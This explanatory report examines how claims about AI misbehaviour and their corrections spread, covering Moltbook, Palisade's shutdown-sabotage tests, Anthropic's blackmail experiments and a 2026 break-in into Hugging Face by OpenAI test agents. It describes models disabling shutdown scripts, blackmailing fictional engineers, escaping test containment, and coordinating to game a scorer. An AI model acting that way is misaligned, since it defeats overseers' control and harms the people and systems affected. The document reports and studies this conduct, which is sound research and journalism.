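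Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six viral themes and checked the timing of the account behind it. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the site shut down following the discovery of the security hole. When the site reopened, every agent needed new login credentials.

| Theme | Posting pattern of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
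|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's own instructions |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

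None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but this doesn't show that people started all six. The timing of posts suggests a person in only three cases. An earlier version of the preprint, which Complex quoted, reported the same breakdown, with three accounts that posted irregularly, one in between and two with too few posts to classify. The verdict on hostility to humans is based on the theme's steep fall after the shutdown, which Li takes as a sign that it needed human effort to keep going. The theme could instead have faded because the joke had stopped being funny. Talk of "my human" also fell, by almost fourfold, and Li does not attribute that fall to people, so a fall alone doesn't show that a human was the author.

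The largest gap, which Li acknowledges, is that nobody knows for certain which posts people prompted, so the method can't be checked against known cases. 82% of accounts posted too rarely to classify, and promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts did not match the timing results. Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown for validation. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 88% were irregular ones, as one would expect if people were logging back in by hand. But Li contradicts this elsewhere in the preprint, writing that the regular agents resumed before the human operators. Li also describes the shutdown as 44 hours long, although the listed start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warned that errors may remain.

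Li also argues from the style of the posts. The first post about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, which Li considers more consistent with careful human writing. This is weak evidence, because any current language model can write such a post in seconds.

The study is good evidence against treating the viral posts as spontaneous behavior, because the people who called them spontaneous had no evidence that the agents had acted alone. It is much weaker evidence that humans wrote the posts, but some coverage went further. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quotes a claim from *MIT Technology Review* that agents do nothing people haven't prompted them to do. This is true in the sense that somebody sets up every agent, but an owner who tells an agent to take part in a forum has not chosen what it will write there.

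### What the public figures show about reach

None of the three cases has public audience figures for both the claim and the correction. For the chatbots, the best available measure is Quartz's remark that other outlets had published "dozens" of misleading articles. The drone story has somewhat better numbers. According to Channel 4, the Vice article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours of publication, and Full Fact mentions one tweet with hundreds of shares. Interactions don't measure readership, and some will have come from people who didn't believe the story. There seems to be no matching figure for the correction. Vice corrected the story on the same page, so even a complete count for that page would combine readers of the original and corrected versions.

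The figures that circulated about Moltbook describe the site, not the people who heard about it. Li counted nearly 43,000 posts on January 31 alone, but most people who heard about Moltbook saw a few screenshots on other platforms or read a news story. It is unknown how many of them later saw Stewart's findings.

We therefore can't tell whether any of these corrections reached 5% or 50% of the people who had seen the claim. The coverage suggests that they spread further than a typical retraction notice. Citi FM, a radio station in Ghana, republished the BBC's article on the chatbots as *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017). The three cases are also a biased sample. They are well known partly because their debunkings succeeded, and a false story whose correction nobody noticed would not appear on this list.

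### Why the Moltbook debunking traveled

Speed probably helped the Moltbook correction get attention, since people were still arguing about the story when the doubts appeared. But speed can't explain why Moltbook was different, because the chatbot and drone corrections were at least as fast. Having someone to blame doesn't explain it either, because all three stories had that, whether it was careless newspapers, a colonel or app marketers.

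A clearer difference is that the debunking of Moltbook was a new story in itself. The report that people were pretending to be robots on a site that bans people was funny even to someone who had never heard of Crustafarianism, and a leak of private messages was news whether or not anyone had believed in an AI uprising. Colonel Hamilton's admission that he had misspoken mattered mainly to people who had heard the original drone story. The contrast fits the version of LaCroix and colleagues' model in which a correction can spread to people who never believed the claim. Moltbook also stayed online, so each new finding gave journalists a reason to return to it, whereas the drone story left nothing to investigate once Hamilton had withdrawn it.

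The debunking of Moltbook may have drawn attention for other reasons. The original story was very large, and widely known claims are predicted to be easier to retract. By 2026 many more journalists also covered AI full time, and some of them remembered 2017. Three cases without audience figures can't separate these causes. A better test would compare corrections of equally famous claims, some with a story of their own and some that only retract the original.

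### How the claims came back

The original versions of the first two stories are still easy to find. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) now includes a note that the researchers were not afraid of the results, but its headline is unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* includes the Air Force's denial in the text but not in the headline. In February 2026, Firstpost's *Rogue Weapon* still had a headline about a drone going "berserk". TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* was still online under that title in May 2026. Its opening sentence makes clear that the death was simulated, but anyone who sees only the headline in search results could believe that a real official died.

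Some stories were also repeated after they had been corrected. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) rated false an Instagram video that presented the simulation as real. The video was posted on June 2, the day Hamilton's correction appeared, and the fact-check came out three days later. *Fortune* published Kahn's skeptical article on February 3, 2026, and three days later ran Huamani's Associated Press report under a headline in which agents "plot to overthrow humans". The report included a section explaining that experts considered such panic premature. The headline experiments by Ecker and colleagues suggest that some readers will have remembered the headline's claim better than the experts' view.

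The chatbot story is also still cited as an example of a media panic, and Kahn used it that way when he interviewed Batra about Moltbook. Batra saw people in both cases ready to find intentions in text that had a mechanical explanation. The mechanisms differed, though. Facebook's bots drifted from English because training rewarded them for good deals but not for good English. Moltbook's agents were no longer learning, and they wrote about secret languages in ordinary English, probably because their training data contained many stories about machines that do so.

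Batra said the agents' training data no doubt included coverage of his experiment. "We're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo," he told Kahn. Nobody has tested whether the 2017 articles influenced any post on Moltbook, and decades of science fiction could have had the same effect without them. If Batra is right, the agents repeated the story even though their training data also included articles debunking it.

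## Reanalyses of the shutdown and blackmail experiments

The drone story was discredited because there was no evidence that anyone had run the test. Two claims from May 2025 also spread within days, but they came from real experiments, and the main critics accept what the models did. In one experiment, OpenAI's models disabled a script that would have switched off the computer they were using. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. The later arguments are about why the models did this and whether they would do it outside a test.

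### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that investigates dangerous AI capabilities, gave each model a series of simple math problems. After the third problem, a message warned that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. The model could ask for it and lose the remaining problems, or first alter the shutdown script and carry on. Palisade ran the test 100 times per model with the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" and 100 times without it. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) reported the results, which Palisade had posted on X.

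| Model | Developer | Runs with sabotage, no instruction | Runs with sabotage, instruction to allow shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 79 | 7 |
| codex-mini | OpenAI | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 9 | 0 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3 | 0 |

Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered in either version. When o3 interfered, it usually overwrote the script, but once it redefined the command the script relied on, so that the command only printed "intercepted".

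The two columns measure different things. In the 79 runs, o3 had a task to finish and nobody had told it to accept being switched off. In the 7 runs, it disobeyed an explicit instruction, which is rarer but more worrying. With only 100 runs, a count of 7 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 13%, so the results don't show that codex-mini is more disobedient than o3.

Some of the coverage left out this distinction. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* added "and it refused" in its headline, although o3 had allowed the shutdown in 93 of the 100 runs that included the instruction. The article's text did describe the sabotage as occasional. Hindustan Times' *AI models bypassed explicit orders to shut down, say researchers* (2025) reported a tendency to "self preserve", which is one possible explanation of the counts, but the counts don't establish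 it.

### Google DeepMind's reanalysis

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models produce the outputs they do, built its own version of the test from transcripts Palisade had released. The model had to keep requesting problems until none were left and then submit all its answers together, so a shutdown after the third problem would prevent it from submitting any. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. It counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that would trigger the shutdown.

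| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The team also tried the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs of each, and both models always complied. Zero failures in 500 runs makes a true failure rate above about 0.6% unlikely, but it doesn't rule out rarer failures.

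Gemini's written reasoning was consistent with this. When it didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In a third of the failures without an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures with the warning, but 89% of them included this speculation. The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive. The last row of the table is good evidence for this, because a model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist after handing in its answers.

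The DeepMind team's strict scoring makes the change from 84% to 100% look more dramatic than it was. The team counted a model as failing if it tried to save its work or looked at the script before accepting the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and by that measure Gemini had never failed when it had the instruction. The DeepMind team's clearer prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The results for o3 matter more for the original claim, since o3's behavior had caused the headlines.

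### What each side established

Palisade had already tested the same objection. On July 5, 2025, shortly before the DeepMind team posted its analysis, Palisade published follow-up experiments in response to commenters who blamed conflicting instructions. It tried four clearer prompts, the first of which told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The last added that this should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's reasoning models often continued it. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when told to allow it with the task unfinished.

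Palisade had also made several small changes to the setup that increased sabotage, so the rise in codex-mini's rate from 12% in the first tests to 47% doesn't show that clearer wording made it worse. The largest effect came from moving the instruction into the system prompt, where an application's developer puts standing orders. OpenAI trains its models to give these orders more weight than a user's requests, so the move should have reduced sabotage. Palisade could not explain why sabotage increased instead. It also found that o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown more than twice as often when set to reason for longer.

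When the DeepMind team put Palisade's clearer prompts into its own version of the test, it also found that they worked less well than its own wording. The two groups therefore agree that some explicit instructions eliminate the behavior, while others that a person would find perfectly clear do not. The DeepMind team concludes from this sensitivity that the test can't reveal whether a model wants to survive, while Palisade concludes that developers can't rely on a model to obey a plain instruction to let itself be switched off. They can both be right. But the DeepMind team reported no results for codex-mini, the model for which Palisade gave the 47% figure, so it has not shown that better wording would solve the problem in that model.

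Palisade saw substantially more sabotage from every model it tested with an added warning that the model would "never run again", but a similar warning made no difference in the DeepMind team's experiment. The likely reason is that the DeepMind team combined its warning with an instruction that shutdown took priority, whereas Palisade compared its warning with a more ordinary prompt. A threat may increase sabotage only when the instructions leave the model some room to choose. Palisade cautioned that its warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognized it as fiction.

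Whether the models have a survival drive may matter less than the coverage implied. TechRepublic noted that the researcher Steve Omohundro warned in 2008 that advanced AI might develop drives for self-preservation. The usual argument is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its math problems fits that argument well. The reanalysis removed most of the evidence that the models valued survival for its own sake, but not this reason for concern. It also suggested that the problem is easy to fix in today's models, provided that the developer foresees the conflict and finds wording that works.

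The DeepMind team described the behavior as a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions, and reserved the word "misalignment" for a model that pursues its own agenda. The word usually has a broader meaning, under which a model that disables the script after being told to allow a shutdown is misaligned whatever its reason. The reanalysis corrected the claim about motive by weakening it, while Palisade's follow-up partly strengthened the claim about disobedience. Palisade then expanded its experiments and published them as a full paper that September.

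### The blackmail tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with a 120-page system card. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the scenario left the model two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* adds that the prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described a replacement that shared its values.

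A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent called Alex, which discovered that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day. The researchers varied whether Alex had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction and whether it was threatened with replacement.

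| Condition (100 runs per model) | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | 96% | 95% | 80% | 65% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% | 78% | 0% | 1% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Headlines mostly quoted the top left figure. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, applied it to "leading AI models" in general, but rates varied widely between models. In the first condition, GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none, although a small change to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%. The second row is also hard to explain with a single account of self-preservation. Two of these models blackmailed almost only when they also had a goal to defend, while the other two usually did so under the threat alone.

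The researchers acknowledged that they had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave more, and that they had closed off alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that Kyle's possible successors agreed with him. The researchers also noted that the important facts appeared close together, so the model may have used the affair because an affair mentioned in a story usually matters to the plot. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The 96% rate therefore applies to this scenario and can't be used to estimate how often Claude blackmails anyone.

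But two of the study's results are harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed 37% of the time, down from 96%, when it was instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage. Models from other companies also misbehaved at similar rates, although nobody had tuned the scenario to them.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real (21.4% of 500 runs), and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test (64.8% of the 500). Anthropic suggested that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail. This is possible, but the model may instead have gone along with the fiction more fully in some runs, and in those runs both called it real and acted out the plot.

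The same numbers also imply an overall blackmail rate of at most about 30%, far below the 86% and 96% in the table. Blackmail in the two groups accounts for about 12% and 4% of all runs, and the limit assumes that the model also blackmailed in all of the 13.8% of runs where it did not commit itself on whether the scenario was a test. Much of the widely reported rate apparently depended on the model not considering that question.

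### The comparison with talking apes

The most detailed critique is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The paper compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many people took it as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the answers without realizing it.

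Summerfield and colleagues saw four similar faults in the AI research: it relied on anecdotes, often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in terms of human wishes and beliefs that the results did not justify. As an example of the first fault, they cited an older report from OpenAI that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model.

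They objected that the blackmail scenario was so contrived that it showed what models can do but revealed little about what they tend to do. They also argued that the shutdown tests gave models two incompatible instructions, and that any model would waver between them. They proposed giving a model the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, such as telling it to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavered just as much, its behavior in the original tests would seem menacing only because of the shutdown story.

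The complaint about missing controls doesn't fit either experiment very well, since Palisade compared results with and without its instruction and Anthropic included a condition in which no model blackmailed. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledged that not every criticism applied to every paper. The objection that the experiments were contrived is sound, but Anthropic had already made most of it. Summerfield and colleagues made a more useful contribution by asking researchers to decide in advance which results would count against scheming, so that they couldn't treat every odd action as evidence for it.

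Summerfield and colleagues also compared the models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison is a good reason not to infer lasting desires from a single performance, but it is less reassuring about the risk, because an AI agent with a real email account could send a real threat while playing a part.

### Anthropic's account of the cause

On May 8, 2026, Anthropic published its explanation in a short article and a longer technical version by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, both titled *Teaching Claude Why*. The explanation partly matches the critics'. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would, drawing on the science fiction in its earliest training data.

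Later training failed to override this habit because nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. Claude learned how to behave in a chat, but this did not carry over to running an email account.

The evidence for this account is indirect. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the same model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer acting as the character it was trained to be. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehavior. Both results fit the explanation, but the new stories could have helped even if stories about evil AI didn't cause the misbehavior, and nobody has trained a comparable model without those stories about evil AI. The explanation based on a gap in the safety training is better supported, because improving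 that training had large effects.

| Change | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Average of three kinds of misbehavior | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI reasoning about its values | Average of three kinds of misbehavior | 22% | 3% |
| Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AIs | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |
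| From Claude Opus 4 to every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 | Blackmail | Up to 96% | 0% |

The first three rows describe experiments on research versions of the models, and only the last describes models that Anthropic released. The table omits the most efficient remedy in the experiments, in which Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to give thoughtful advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples but used about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

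That broader result matters because a developer can reach zero on a test by training for it. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The zero for Haiku 4.5 is therefore weak evidence of better character. The zero for Opus 4.5 is stronger evidence, since Anthropic never trained it on such scenarios. But the blackmail test was famous by June 2025, so the training data of later models could include accounts of it, and those models might recognize it.

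Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. Other evidence from 2026 supports their caution. In April, the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) logged research in which pressure led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail and cheat in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the progress on the original blackmail test but reported four other kinds of failure in recent models from several developers.

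### Why a fix does not retract the first result

A later model's good behavior doesn't refute a finding about an earlier one, so it would be inaccurate to summarize this history as "Claude used to blackmail people, but that turned out to be wrong". The second result depends on the first, because a fall from 96% to zero is meaningful only if the 96% was real. A failed replication would have required someone to run the published scenario on Claude Opus 4 itself and find little or no blackmail.

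The fix narrowed the range of systems to which the first claim applies. It is wrong to say in late 2026 that Claude blackmails its users, because the victims were fictional and the newer models don't do it in that test. The more general claim, that safety training can leave serious gaps when a developer gives models new abilities, now has more support because Anthropic's 2026 account describes such a gap in detail. That account covers only Anthropic's models and gives no reason to think that the other developers in the 2025 study have solved the problem.

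The reanalysis of the shutdown tests is a different kind of correction because it examined the same behavior, partly in the same model, and offered another explanation for it. If that explanation is right, the claim that o3 wanted to survive was unsupported from the start.

### Which stages made the news

No source provides comparable totals of news stories for each stage. The closest to a common measure is a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), an entry dated May 25, covers the shutdown tests. Two days later, OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) combined them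 with the blackmail test. Its machine-written summary mentions threats "against engineers" but omits that the engineers were fictional.

Even a complete count from this monitor would favor alarming news, because the monitor collects incidents and hazards, and an analysis concluding that a hazard was smaller than people thought is neither. The April 2026 research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 qualified for an entry, but a reassuring reanalysis might not. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, has a similar slant. It includes HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) and the Hindustan Times story, although both are about tests rather than real-world events.

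Axios, *Fortune*, HuffPost and eWeek covered the original blackmail result, and *Fortune* returned to it in June 2025. The Indian broadcaster NDTV's page of stories about Palisade Research lists reports from May 26 and 27 on the original shutdown tests, including one about Elon Musk's reaction. General news coverage of the DeepMind reanalysis is hard to find, though some may exist.

By contrast, news outlets in both Europe and the United States covered Anthropic's May 2026 account of the blackmail within a week. How soon each appeared can't explain the difference, since the reanalysis came about two months after the claim it corrected and Anthropic's account came almost a year after the original report.

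Part of the reason is probably who published each one. Anthropic published its account on its own website and promoted it on X, where it had an audience that already knew the story. In LaCroix and colleagues' model, too, a correction works better when it comes from the source of the claim. The DeepMind team posted its work on a research forum as a brief investigation of another group's experiment. The post drew a long argument among safety researchers, and such a forum may reach many of the people who design these tests. But there are no public figures on how many people read the post, or how many of them had seen the original headlines.

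The content also differed. The idea that a machine learned villainy from science fiction is a story in itself, as the debunking of Moltbook was, but "the instructions were ambiguous" is not. The Next Web put the idea in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Rogelberg's *‘Maybe me too’* (2026) led with Musk's half-joking admission that he might have written some of the texts responsible. Journalists covering Anthropic's account could also repeat the blackmail scene in full and then add the explanation, whereas a report on the DeepMind analysis would have had to tell readers that an earlier story meant less than it had seemed to.

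Articles that retold the scene introduced new errors. Rogelberg wrote that across 16 models "Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios", but the 16 included other companies' models, and the 96% was the share of runs of one scenario. The Next Web correctly warned that 96% is not a real-world rate, but it described the remedy as stories in which characters face the same kind of dilemma and choose better. Kutasov and colleagues say that their stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Both articles emphasized the stories about evil AI more than the gap in safety training, although the gap is the better-supported part of the explanation.

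Many readers will therefore have seen the correction as a repeat of the original claim. This may have suited the test's purpose. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the test was meant to produce "visceral" results to describe to policymakers.

These two cases can't show whether reassuring corrections get less attention than alarming ones, because they differ in publisher, promotion and subject. Two papers from 2026 offer a closer comparison, since both appeared on the same Anthropic blog and followed up the same famous study. Kutasov and colleagues reported that Anthropic had largely solved the original blackmail problem, and a few months later Lynch and colleagues reported new failures. However, no count of the news stories about each paper seems to be available.

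## The Hugging Face break-in, where corrections ran in both directions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. These were real systems, whereas the shutdown and blackmail tests used invented settings. Over the next two months, the companies, outside investigators and journalists kept revising the story, making it sometimes less alarming and sometimes more. Because these corrections concern one event and often appeared in the same outlets, they can be compared more closely than corrections to two separate stories.

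OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent has to use a specific flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

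### How the account changed

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an AI agent system but did not know which model was behind it. It suggested either a commercial model whose safety rules somebody had bypassed or an open model without such rules, and both implied a human attacker. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own test, which changed the story from criminal use of AI to misalignment.

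The fullest accounts appeared on August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and two outside groups published a 91-page one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

| Date (2026) | Account | Main addition or change |
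|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent system broke in; the model is unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model", and they were looking for the test's solutions |
| July 27 | Hugging Face, technical timeline | The attack lasted from July 9 to 13 and involved about 17,600 actions, some of them launched from another company's infrastructure |
| July 28 | OpenAI, first update | No model planned for upcoming release took part; the agents also used four accounts on four other services |
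| July 29 | Hugging Face, edited timeline | The other company, Modal, was not itself compromised |
| July 29 | OpenAI, second update | METR and Redwood Research will assess the models' behavior |
| August 5 | OpenAI, conference talk | The agents had used improvised message boards since May |
| August 26 | OpenAI, technical report | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June |
| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored |

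The break-in was already news before anyone knew of OpenAI's role. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI's admission then became international news. The German broadcaster DW covered it in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), though some guidance for journalists discourages the phrase "went rogue". The admission was a correction that strengthened the original claim, and it probably reached more people than the report it corrected, though OpenAI's fame as the maker of ChatGPT could explain much of the difference.

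In late November, Hugging Face's first post still described the model as unknown and had no correction note. Someone who finds the post through a search could conclude that nobody ever identified the attacker.

### The "second company" and the "pre-release model"

Modal Labs rents computing power to developers. On July 28 its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agents had got into a customer's testing environment. The customer had left it open to anyone on the internet. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai reported this for Reuters and added in their second sentence that, according to Modal's executives, Modal itself had not been hacked.

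Other outlets handled the distinction unevenly. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) had an accurate headline, but the text called Modal the second company the agents had hacked. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted Bubna's statement that the platform was unharmed. Nolan's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026), in *Fortune*, also had an accurate headline, but its opening sentence referred to a breached "second technology company". Paganini's *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agent Breached Second Company, Report Says* (2026) had the error in the headline but mentioned the customer in the text. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) carried Bubna's denial on July 30.

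Hugging Face had not named Modal in its timeline, but on July 29 it edited the page to clarify that Modal's infrastructure was intact. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote that the company had "quietly updated" the post. Earlier readers of the 23-page timeline could easily have missed the change, but this probably did little harm, because Modal had already given its denial to Reuters. A company without press contacts would have had to rely much more on the edited page to correct the record.

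The correction cleared Modal, but the agents had broken into a customer's environment and used it as a base for the main attack. An accurate headline would still have reported another victim.

OpenAI also offered reassurance about the models involved. On July 21 it had mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a product about to go on sale. On July 28 it explained that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Forlini reported the clarification and criticized the original wording as vague. But the break-in also involved a model already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the version customers used. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 5% of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol and about 95% to the prototype.

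A month later, OpenAI's technical report described a separate episode on July 19, in which another internal model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, although OpenAI had trained it differently in the final stages. The July 28 statement remained accurate because it covered only the attack on Hugging Face, but anyone who took it as a general assurance about OpenAI's upcoming models was too reassured.

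### Four accounts become four hacked services

A detail in the July 28 update also changed as people repeated it. OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used login details they found exposed online to enter four accounts on four services. They only read data in two of the accounts, and OpenAI had seen no wider harm to the services. The number of accounts made the story more alarming, but the agents' limited activity in them made it less so.

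Someone who logs in to your email with a leaked password has entered your account but has not hacked your email provider. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), a machine-written summary from the OECD's incident monitor, immediately missed this distinction and reported breaches of "four other platforms". Forlini's July 29 article correctly described four accounts, but three weeks later, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face "and four other unnamed services".

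The retelling repeated the number without its limits, possibly because a short background sentence has room for only one of them, rather than because the reporter preferred the more alarming version. Either way, the effect on a reader is the same. But the monitor did not always err in this direction. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an entry with the same date, noted that nobody had breached Modal's core platform.

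### Hundreds of agents and a late alarm

In July many reports referred to a single "rogue agent". Hugging Face's first post had mentioned a swarm of short-lived computing environments, but a reader could easily have taken that for one attacker's equipment. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents had discovered an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

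These numbers are poor evidence about how a typical agent behaves alone, but much better evidence that agents of this kind can draw one another into an attack once they make contact. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board. Of the agents active on it while the attack was growing quickly, over 90% joined in, even though they recognized that it was outside their task and unethical.

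OpenAI's technical report also changed the account of how the company had discovered the activity. On July 21 OpenAI had written that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true but incomplete. The alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. On July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

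There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. These facts may matter more than the number of agents because they concern whether people would notice the next attack in time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, put the late discovery first among her main points and described the 700 attackers further down.

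### From stealing answers to fooling the scorer

On July 21 OpenAI said that the models had broken in to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The OECD monitor's first entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), also described the aim as cheating on the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

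Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they then spent most of their effort making the flags look honestly earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

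The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so they could have submitted their flags immediately and received full marks without the break-in.

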